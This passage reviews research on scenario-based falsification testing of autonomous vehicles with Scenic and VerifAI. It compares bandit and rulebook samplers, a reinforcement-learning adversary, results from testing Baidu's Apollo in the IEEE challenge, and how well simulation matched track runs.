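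The comparison with the merged objective isn't very informative either. The merged objective counts a test as a failure only if it breaks every rule, so a test that breaks four rules scores the same as one that breaks none. Until the first failure, the cross-entropy sampler gets no useful feedback and is in effect sampling at random. A fairer baseline would have scored each test by the number of rules it broke, which also rewards partial progress and needs no rulebook.

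### Credit for lesser failures

In 2024, Chang and others in Seshia's group at Berkeley, not including Fremont, criticised the bandit sampler for discarding information it had gathered. In their example, five rules are ranked in a chain. The search first finds tests that break the lower four rules, then one that breaks only the top rule. Breaking the top rule counts as a more serious failure, so the sampler deletes its counts for the earlier failures and has to find them again. This matters if the aim is to find a test that breaks all five rules.

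Suppose a bucket produces the lesser failure three times in nine visits, then produces the worse one on its tenth visit. Its failure rate drops from 0.33 to 0.10, and the rate of every bucket that wasn't part of that last test drops to zero.

Chang and colleagues' sampler keeps all the failures and weights each by its error value, the sum that gives higher-priority objectives more weight. The failure part of a bucket's score becomes

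$$\hat{\mu}_j = \frac{\text{sum of the error values from bucket } j}{T_j \times e_{\max}},$$

where $e_{\max}$ is the error value of a test that breaks every rule. In the example, the three lesser failures have an error value of 15 each and the worse one has 16, out of a possible 31. The bucket's new score is 61/310, or about 0.20, and other buckets keep the credit for their earlier failures.

The printed algorithm also changes the exploration bonus. After each test, it adds $e_{\max}$ instead of 1 to the visit count used to calculate the bonus. With $e_{\max} = 31$, the bonus is about 5.6 times smaller than in the 2021 formula, so the new sampler explores less when the rulebook is large. Users can offset this with a coefficient that scales the bonus. In Chang and colleagues' plots, higher values of the coefficient spread the tests more widely and lowered the average error value. Comparing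 the two samplers at one setting therefore mixes the effect of the new credit rule with that of a smaller bonus.

### Rulebooks that change during a drive

Chang and colleagues' other objection was that the 2021 rulebooks were fixed. They describe a car that has to cross the centre line to get round an obstruction in its lane. Staying in the lane should take priority while the obstruction is far away, so that the car doesn't cross too early, but avoiding the obstruction should take priority once the car is close. After the car has passed, the rule about the obstruction can be dropped.

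A dynamic rulebook contains a set of rules, their priorities and a function that updates both as the simulation's state changes, so it is in effect a sequence of ordinary rulebooks. The software cuts each trajectory wherever the rulebook changes and scores each segment against the rulebook that applies to it. Each segment also has its own sampler, and the samplers take turns, each running a set number of tests.

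This only works if the sequence of rulebooks is known in advance. In one scenario, a central manager lets cars through an intersection in order of arrival, and rules appear and disappear as cars come and go. For such cases, Chang and colleagues use a single sampler that learns from the average normalised error value over all segments. It found more than 100 types of counterexample at the intersection, the worst with a normalised error value of 0.959. But in a lane-change scenario where both methods were possible, the single sampler had lower failure rates than the separate samplers (64.1 against 73.9 per cent in the first segment, and 36.6 against 51.4 per cent in the second).

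To compare changing and fixed rulebooks, the group merged the rules for each driving scenario into one fixed rulebook. The changing rulebook gave a higher average error value in all eight driving segments. The largest relative difference was in the approach to the obstruction, where 31.3 per cent of tests were counterexamples with the changing rulebook and 5.7 per cent with the fixed one. The Halton sampler, which does not learn from earlier tests, reached 10.0 per cent there, so the fixed rulebook seems to have drawn the search towards failures later in the drive. With the bandit sampler in both searches, the figures were 16.9 and 5.7 per cent, so the changing rulebook accounts for much of the gain on its own.

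The drawback of the changing rulebook is that a drive with three segments needs three searches, but some requirements can't be handled without one. In one scenario, a household robot must first keep away from a person while it fetches a box and then approach the same person to deliver it. No fixed rulebook can sensibly contain both rules, so the group reported no fixed-rulebook results for the robot.

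### The bandit sampler against its successor

The next comparison tested all the samplers with the changing rulebooks. The table shows the mean normalised error value of the tests in each segment. A higher value means the search found more or worse failures.

| Segment | Chang and colleagues' sampler | Bandit | Halton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction: approaching | 0.313 | 0.169 | 0.100 |
| Obstruction: passing | 0.725 | 0.668 | 0.516 |
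| Obstruction: afterwards | 0.571 | 0.753 | 0.299 |
| Lane change: before completion | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.289 |
| Lane change: afterwards | 0.471 | 0.437 | 0.297 |
| Intersection: approaching | 0.547 | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Intersection: crossing | 0.819 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| Intersection: afterwards | 0.302 | 0.214 | 0.251 |
| Robot: fetching the box | 0.743 | 0.776 | 0.748 |
| Robot: delivering it | 0.836 | 0.824 | 0.822 |

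The new sampler beat the bandit in eight of the ten segments. The exceptions were the stretch after the obstruction, where 75.3 per cent of the bandit's tests were counterexamples against 57.1 per cent of the new sampler's, and the robot's first task, where the figures were 92.5 and 86.3 per cent. Although the bandit sampler learns from every test, it also did worse than Halton in three segments.

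Only one rule is left in the stretch after the obstruction, so there are no lesser failures to discard and the error value is just 0 or 1. The two samplers should therefore behave almost identically there if the bandit uses failure rates. The gap of 18 percentage points suggests either that the bandit used raw counts and therefore explored less, or that results vary a lot between runs. Chang and colleagues used three random seeds for each segment but don't report the spread between them. The percentages for the intersection scenario are all multiples of a third of a per cent, as they would be with 300 tests in total instead of the stated 900.

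In Chang and colleagues' experiments, all three samplers, including Halton, reached the same maximum error value in every segment, although they argue that the bandit can get stuck and miss larger counterexamples. The new sampler usually found bad failures more often. It may also find worse failures than the others with larger rulebooks or fewer tests, which these experiments didn't try.

Error values don't measure how severely a test breaks a rule. After the lane change, the bandit's tests broke the two distance rules more severely on average, with scores of −2.68 and −1.38, compared with −2.44 and −0.91 for the new sampler.

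Chang and colleagues also report that their sampler took 8.84 seconds per test in the intersection scenario, compared with 11.17 for the bandit and 14.15 for Halton. They take this as a sign of efficiency, but the times probably reflect how long the simulations lasted, since choosing a Halton point takes almost no computation.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) cites both the 2021 and the 2024 work for the bandit sampler in its benchmark. At about 20 seconds per test, all the runs would take about 76 hours on one simulator, but thirty tests per scenario are very few for the sampler to learn from. With five buckets per feature, each bucket gets about six visits, and its bonus under the 2021 formula is then about 1.06. The largest possible difference between two failure rates is 1, so a search with that formula would use most of its tests to explore.

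### Training a driver to cause crashes

All these samplers fix a test's parameters before the simulation starts. Fremont's group at UC Santa Cruz has tried a method that makes decisions throughout the test. In the extended abstract *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) train an adversarial driver by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

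The adversary drives in front of several cars that use adaptive cruise control and a standard lane-changing model. It succeeds if it causes an accident among the cars behind while staying safe itself. At each step, it receives 346 numbers, mostly lidar distance measurements, and sets its steering and acceleration. It earns rewards for moving forward and for speed during the run, and a final reward that depends on the outcome of the attack.

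The group compared it with the cross-entropy sampler in a single-lane platoon and on a multi-lane highway. The counts are averages over four runs of 1,000 tests each, and the last column follows from the counts and times.

| Scenario | Method | Counterexamples | Seconds per simulation | Counterexamples per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Platoon | Reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
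| Multi-lane | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Multi-lane | Reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

Reinforcement learning did better than cross-entropy per test on the multi-lane road and much worse in the platoon. Cross-entropy found more failures per hour of simulation in both, about 2.5 times as many on the multi-lane road and ten times as many in the platoon. Oliver Chang and colleagues correctly describe their method as more sample-efficient on the multi-lane road, but an engineer with a fixed amount of computing time would get more counterexamples from cross-entropy.

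Reinforcement learning could still be worth the time if it found better failures. Its crashes scored higher for risk on the multi-lane road (0.40 against 0.23) but lower in the platoon (0.11 against 0.17). According to the abstract, the counterexamples from reinforcement learning are also more realistic, judged by how closely the adversary's driving resembles an ordinary driver's. The realism averages favour reinforcement learning in both scenarios, but the differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. The method's clearest advantage is that it doesn't need a scripted manoeuvre whose parameters a sampler can vary, so it can find attacks that nobody wrote into the scenario.

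To make simulations faster, the group changed ScenicGym, the software that connects Scenic to reinforcement learning, so that it starts the simulator once and reuses it. With eight simulations in parallel, steps per second rose by 82.8 per cent on a small map, 47.8 per cent on a medium one and 6.0 per cent on the largest. The gain may be slight on large road networks.

The study does not test rulebooks or the 2021 bandit sampler. It uses an adversary with a single combined goal, and for bandit sampling it cites only a different method, from 2019.

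## What the tools found in the Apollo driving software

Most of the experiments so far tested simple driving agents or software that the papers don't name. In *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI*, Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021) used the tools to test Apollo 6.0, a complete, open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Fremont and Ellen Kalvan, both at UC Santa Cruz, were among the eight authors, and the other six were at Berkeley.

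### The challenge

The team did the work for the 2021 Autonomous Driving AI Test Challenge. IEEE, the international engineering association, ran the challenge alongside its conference on AI testing and required every team to test Apollo in SVL, a driving simulator from LG. Teams of up to five people had to turn US accident statistics into simulated tests. Each team had to deliver two sets of scenarios and scripts, the first for a specified route and the second built from given requirements.

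The judges assessed how far each team had automated its testing, from writing scripts to checking results and measuring coverage. They also assessed the models and methods, the demonstrations and the number of scenarios. The published criteria don't mention the number or seriousness of the faults found, so a team with a good method could do well even if it found no faults in Apollo.

According to Infotiv (2021), a Swedish company whose team reached the final, 119 teams entered and 13 became finalists. Under the call for entries, only finalists could submit final papers, so the Berkeley and Santa Cruz team was presumably one of the 13. The IEEE (2021) contents list for the conference includes the team's paper among six challenge papers, without a ranking. Fremont's publication list at UC Santa Cruz shows no prize for the paper, although it notes a best-paper award for another work.

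The entries took quite different approaches. In *An empirical testing of autonomous vehicle simulator system for urban driving*, Seymour, Ho and Luu proposed 576 test cases based on four everyday driving situations. Viswanadha and colleagues wrote ten Scenic programs and used VerifAI to choose the tests.

### Four requirements

The team scored every simulation on four objectives:

- **Distance:** the centre of the ego vehicle stays at least 5 metres from the centre of every other vehicle.
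- **Time to collision:** if both vehicles kept their current speed and direction, they would not come within 5 metres of each other in the next 2 seconds.
- **Progress:** the ego vehicle ends at least 11 metres from where it started.
- **Lane keeping:** its average distance from the centre line of its current lane is less than 0.5 metres.

The search looked for tests that broke as many of these as possible at once.

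The second objective adds less to the first than it seems to. Let $p$ be the other vehicle's position relative to the ego vehicle and $v$ its relative velocity. The monitor solves

$$\lVert p + vt \rVert = 5$$

for the time $t$. When there are two solutions, the earlier one is the moment the vehicles come within 5 metres of each other and the later one is the moment they separate again. The ego vehicle passes if the earlier moment is at least 2 seconds away or the later one is already over. Two cars 25 metres apart and closing head-on at 8 metres per second pass, since they have 2.5 seconds left. At 12 metres per second they have 1.7 seconds and fail.

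But if the vehicles are already within 5 metres, the earlier moment is in the past and the later one is still to come, so the test fails however slowly they are moving. A distance violation is therefore also a time-to-collision violation, unless the vehicles are motionless relative to each other, and a simulation that violates both objectives usually contains only one fault. Over the whole experiment, the team counted 528 violations of the first objective and 532 of the second. The two counts were identical for both samplers in six of the ten scenarios, although in three of those six both were zero.

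### Ten scenarios

The team ran each scenario for 30 minutes with the Halton sampler, which spreads its tests evenly, and for 30 minutes with the bandit sampler, which learns from earlier failures. Each run completed between 51 and 76 simulations, or one every 24 to 35 seconds.

To measure how thoroughly each sampler had searched, the team estimated what it calls ε-coverage. This is the distance from the most isolated point in the feature space $F$ to the nearest test $x_i$:

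$$\varepsilon = \max_{x \in F}\, \min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert.$$

If a speed can lie between 10 and 20 and the tests use 12, 15 and 18, the speeds farthest from any test are 10 and 20. Each is 2 away from the nearest test, so ε is 2. A smaller ε means better coverage. Unlike the confidence intervals in the speed tests, this measure depends on where the tests lie.

| Scenario | Distance violations, Halton | Distance violations, bandit | ε, Halton | ε, bandit |
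|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lane change or slow merge | 52 of 52 | 56 of 56 | – | – |
| 2. Following a car | 9 of 56 | 11 of 53 | 1.245 | 5.249 |
| 3. Parallel parking between cars | 51 of 51 | 52 of 52 | – | – |
| 4. Responding to a school bus | 55 of 60 | 56 of 60 | 0.415 | 6.079 |
| 5. Oncoming car strays into the lane | 30 of 76 | 47 of 53 | 0.903 | 49.976 |
| 6. Pedestrian crosses the road | 54 of 61 | 50 of 60 | 9.497 | 19.702 |
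| 7. Going straight, oncoming car turns left across the path | 0 of 61 | 0 of 58 | 0.122 | 1.099 |
| 8. Left turn, car from the side cuts across | 0 of 57 | 0 of 56 | 1.392 | 3.003 |
| 9. Right turn, car from the side passes | 0 of 55 | 0 of 53 | 1.294 | 2.759 |
| 10. Left turn, pedestrian crosses | 5 of 60 | 0 of 58 | 8.081 | 31.128 |

The team also describes how to combine short scenarios into a longer drive. As the ego vehicle approaches an intersection, Scenic creates the cars for the intersection scenario, lets them act and removes them once the ego vehicle has passed. This could reveal faults that only appear when one situation follows another, but the published counts cover only the ten separate scenarios.

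### Why the bandit sampler did little better

In total, Apollo broke the distance rule in 256 of 589 Halton tests (43 per cent) and 272 of 559 bandit tests (49 per cent). The whole difference comes from scenario 5, where Apollo broke the rule in 89 per cent of bandit tests and 39 per cent of Halton tests. In the other scenarios combined, it broke the rule in about 44 per cent of tests with either sampler.

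Viswanadha and colleagues give two reasons. In many scenarios the failures were spread almost evenly over the feature space, so a sampler that concentrates on dangerous regions had little advantage. They also suspect that about 55 tests per run were too few for the bandit sampler to learn from. The first reason is convincing. In scenarios 1, 3, 4 and 6 nearly every test broke the distance rule, and in scenarios 7 to 9 none did, so no sampler could have done much better than another on that rule.

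The small number of tests is a weaker explanation for the bandit's poor coverage. In the plots for scenario 6, Halton's tests start the ego vehicle 20 to 30 metres from the intersection, while the bandit's start it 22 to 26 metres away. The bandit's tests also cover only about two fifths of the range for each of the pedestrian's two waiting times, so they span about 6 per cent of the volume Halton searched. The bandit sampler is supposed to start by trying every bucket once, which should have taken it to both ends of each range. Sixty tests are enough to do this unless a feature has more than sixty buckets, so the sampler may not have been working as described.

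A fault in the test set-up may also have skewed the bandit sampler's search. In some runs Apollo never received its route and barely moved, which counted as a progress failure. If the same test also broke the usual distance rules, the sampler would discard its counts for lesser failures and favour the speeds and distances used in that test. Progress failures were more common with the bandit (42 tests) than with Halton (17), and 18 of the 42 were in the parking scenario, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

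Halton covered the space better than the bandit in all eight scenarios where the team computed ε. In seven of them, Halton's largest gap was between 2 and 15 times smaller than the bandit's. Scenarios 1 and 3 have no ε value because VerifAI sampled no continuous features there.

The bandit's value of 49.976 in scenario 5 is probably the upper limit of the search rather than a real measurement. The team estimated ε by binary search, which repeatedly halves a range of possible values, and stopped at a tolerance of 0.05. All 16 published values are odd multiples of 50/2048, as they would be if the search started with a range from 0 to 50 and reported the midpoint of the last interval. The highest value such a search can return is 49.976. The three features plotted for this scenario span a region only about 15 units across, so a gap of 50 is possible only if the search also included features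 that the plots omit.

The values aren't comparable between scenarios either, because they combine metres, seconds and throttle settings in a single distance. A throttle that varies between 0.2 and 0.5 hardly affects the result, however badly a sampler covers that range.

### When 5 metres is too close

The distance rule works best in scenario 2, where Apollo follows another car. When two ordinary cars are in line with their centres 5 metres apart, the gap between their bumpers is well under a metre, so the 20 violations in 109 tests were collisions or very near misses.

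The distance rule works badly when cars are side by side, as in the overtaking scenarios of the speed tests. A safe lane change next to another car can break it, and parallel parking between two cars normally means driving even closer to at least one of them. Apollo broke the rule in all 211 tests of these two manoeuvres, which make up 40 per cent of the distance violations. A rule that Apollo breaks in every test can't separate good parking from bad, so these counts are weak evidence against Apollo. The lane-keeping rule has a similar problem, since changing lanes and parking both take the car out of the centre of its lane.

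The pedestrian scenario is harder to interpret. The authors suggest that its many time-to-collision violations may mean Apollo approached the pedestrian faster than a passenger would find comfortable. But a stationary car also breaks the rule if someone walks past within 5 metres of its centre. In the car the group used for its 2020 track test, the front bumper was 2.1 metres ahead of the centre. If that car stopped 2.5 metres short of a pedestrian, their centres would be 4.6 metres apart, and the test would count as a failure on both rules.

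*ViSTA* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2021), another entry in the challenge, set separate limits for clearance to the side and clearance ahead, and made exceptions for unavoidable collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause. At least three experts then reviewed the results and made the final decision. This method wouldn't fail a car simply for parking, but it takes much more work per test and depends on the experts' judgment.

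### The faults in Apollo

Viswanadha and colleagues observed four kinds of bad driving in the simulations:

- Apollo got stuck at stop signs and did not complete its turns.
- It ignored pedestrians, even though they appeared on Dreamview, Apollo's own display.
- It sometimes stopped far beyond the white line at an intersection.
- It ran into the car ahead in scenario 2.

A fifth fault was in the test set-up. The script connecting the simulator to Apollo sometimes failed to request a route, so the car stayed close to its starting position. The team added the progress objective because of this problem. Many of the 59 progress failures therefore came from this fault rather than from a driving decision, and an engineer would want to remove those tests before judging Apollo.

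The number of collisions with the car ahead is unclear. Fremont and colleagues report "a few dozen", but their table for scenario 2 lists only 20 distance violations. Nearly any collision between two ordinary cars in line would bring their centres within 5 metres, so the table allows for about 20 collisions at most. The others may have happened in runs outside the table, or the phrase may be imprecise. The collisions are still the most serious fault reported and the one that the distance rule measures best.

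The four objectives seem to have missed some of the other faults. Apollo got stuck in several intersection runs, but none of the tests in scenarios 7 to 10 counted as a progress failure. A car can pass by driving 11 metres to a stop sign and staying there for the rest of the simulation, without ever meeting the traffic it was supposed to deal with. Apollo broke only the lane-keeping rule in 340 tests of scenarios 7 to 9, perhaps partly because some cars never entered the intersection. Piazzoni and colleagues avoided this problem by failing any test in which the car did not reach its destination in time. The four objectives also don't cover stopping beyond the line, so someone had to notice that fault by watching the simulations.

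### Testing predictions separately

A failure of the whole car doesn't show which part of the software caused it. In the same year, members of the group used Scenic and VerifAI to test a single component, a neural network called LaneGCN that predicts where nearby vehicles will go (Indaheng, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation*). Their platform records how each vehicle moves in CARLA, gives LaneGCN the first part of the recording and compares its predictions with the rest.

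This avoids the difficulty with the distance rule, because the simulator provides the correct answer. LaneGCN makes several predictions at once, and a test counts as a miss if all of them end too far from the vehicle's true position. The group wrote 25 Scenic programs and reported results for five. LaneGCN missed in 2 to 3 per cent of tests when the oncoming vehicle drove roughly straight or changed lane once. When the oncoming vehicle turned left across an intersection, the miss rate was 31 per cent if the ego vehicle went straight and 49 per cent if it turned right. Indaheng and colleagues suggest that the more complex manoeuvres were harder to predict, though five scenarios are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

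Fremont and colleagues also measured the gain from running simulations in parallel, using up to 100 tests of one scenario. Two workers were 1.51 times as fast as one. Five were 3.09 times as fast, less than the average of 3.9 in the earlier speed tests. They attribute part of the shortfall to the sampler, which still chose its tests one at a time.

### From simulation to a test track

All these failures happened in simulation. Kim points out that a failure caused by artificial sensor data may not occur with real data and, worse, that a system may drive without error in simulation and then fail on the road. The group had tested both possibilities a year before the challenge, with LG and the American Automobile Association's branch for northern California, Nevada and Utah.

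For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues ran the same tests in simulation and on a track. They built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and used it in LG's simulator. In their scenario, a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and walks on. They varied the delay before the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. They counted a test as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

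VerifAI generated 1,294 simulations, of which 2 per cent were unsafe. The unsafe ones did not follow a simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed. The group chose seven test cases for the track: two unsafe, three marginally safe and two clearly safe. A real Lincoln MKZ ran Apollo 3.5 while a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across its path. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs.

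| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

The track results matched the simulation in 5 of 8 runs (62.5 per cent) when the simulation was unsafe and in 14 of 15 (93.3 per cent) when it was safe. With so few runs, these rates are very uncertain. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval for the first rate would be about 24 to 91 per cent, but they were repeated runs of only seven test cases and so not fully independent. Even so, track runs were unsafe far more often when the simulation was unsafe than when it was safe. The simulator evidently helped the group find dangerous tests, since only 2 per cent of the simulations were unsafe and a random choice would mostly have produced safe tests.

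In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the pedestrian dummy after Apollo failed to detect it for at least a second. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The other four runs were unsafe because Apollo's planner switched between giving way and trying to pass first. These explanations are the group's hypotheses, based on replays of the recorded data.

Results of the same test could also vary widely between runs. In one marginal case, the closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. In another, it was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in the first track run, the only unsafe result among the tests that had seemed safe. Some of the variation arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

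Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track, to see how much of the difference came from the simulator. They compared the paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch in position or timing. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, and the group concluded that the simulation was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. Repeated simulations with identical settings also differed, by 1 to 4 metres or seconds on average. The simulator was deterministic, so this variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

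That last result matters for the 2021 experiment, which counted each simulation once. If Apollo 6.0 varied as much as version 3.5, some counterexamples would probably pass when repeated, and some passing simulations would fail. Running each counterexample several times would show which ones fail consistently. Fremont and colleagues suggest that tests with less variation are more likely to carry over to a track.

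The agreement rates from the track test don't apply to the challenge results, so it would be wrong to assume that 62.5 per cent of the 528 distance violations would happen on a real road. The track test covered one scenario at one site, with an older version of Apollo and half the distance threshold. Under the challenge's 5-metre threshold, 10 of the 23 track runs would have counted as unsafe instead of 6.

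Apollo had already hit a dummy in the track test, which makes the reported problem with pedestrians more plausible, but the two faults differ. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo 3.5 braked and then repeatedly inched forward, whereas the team reported that version 6.0 ignored pedestrians entirely. That could be a fault in the newer software or another problem with its connection to the simulator, and the published results don't show which.

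Repeating the 2021 tests has since become harder. LG suspended active development of SVL on 1 January 2022 and promised to keep its cloud service running only until the end of that June. The source code remained public, but the latest release needed the cloud service to download maps and vehicles and to start simulations. SORA SVL, a community project, began work on a local replacement for the cloud service so that researchers could keep using the simulator.
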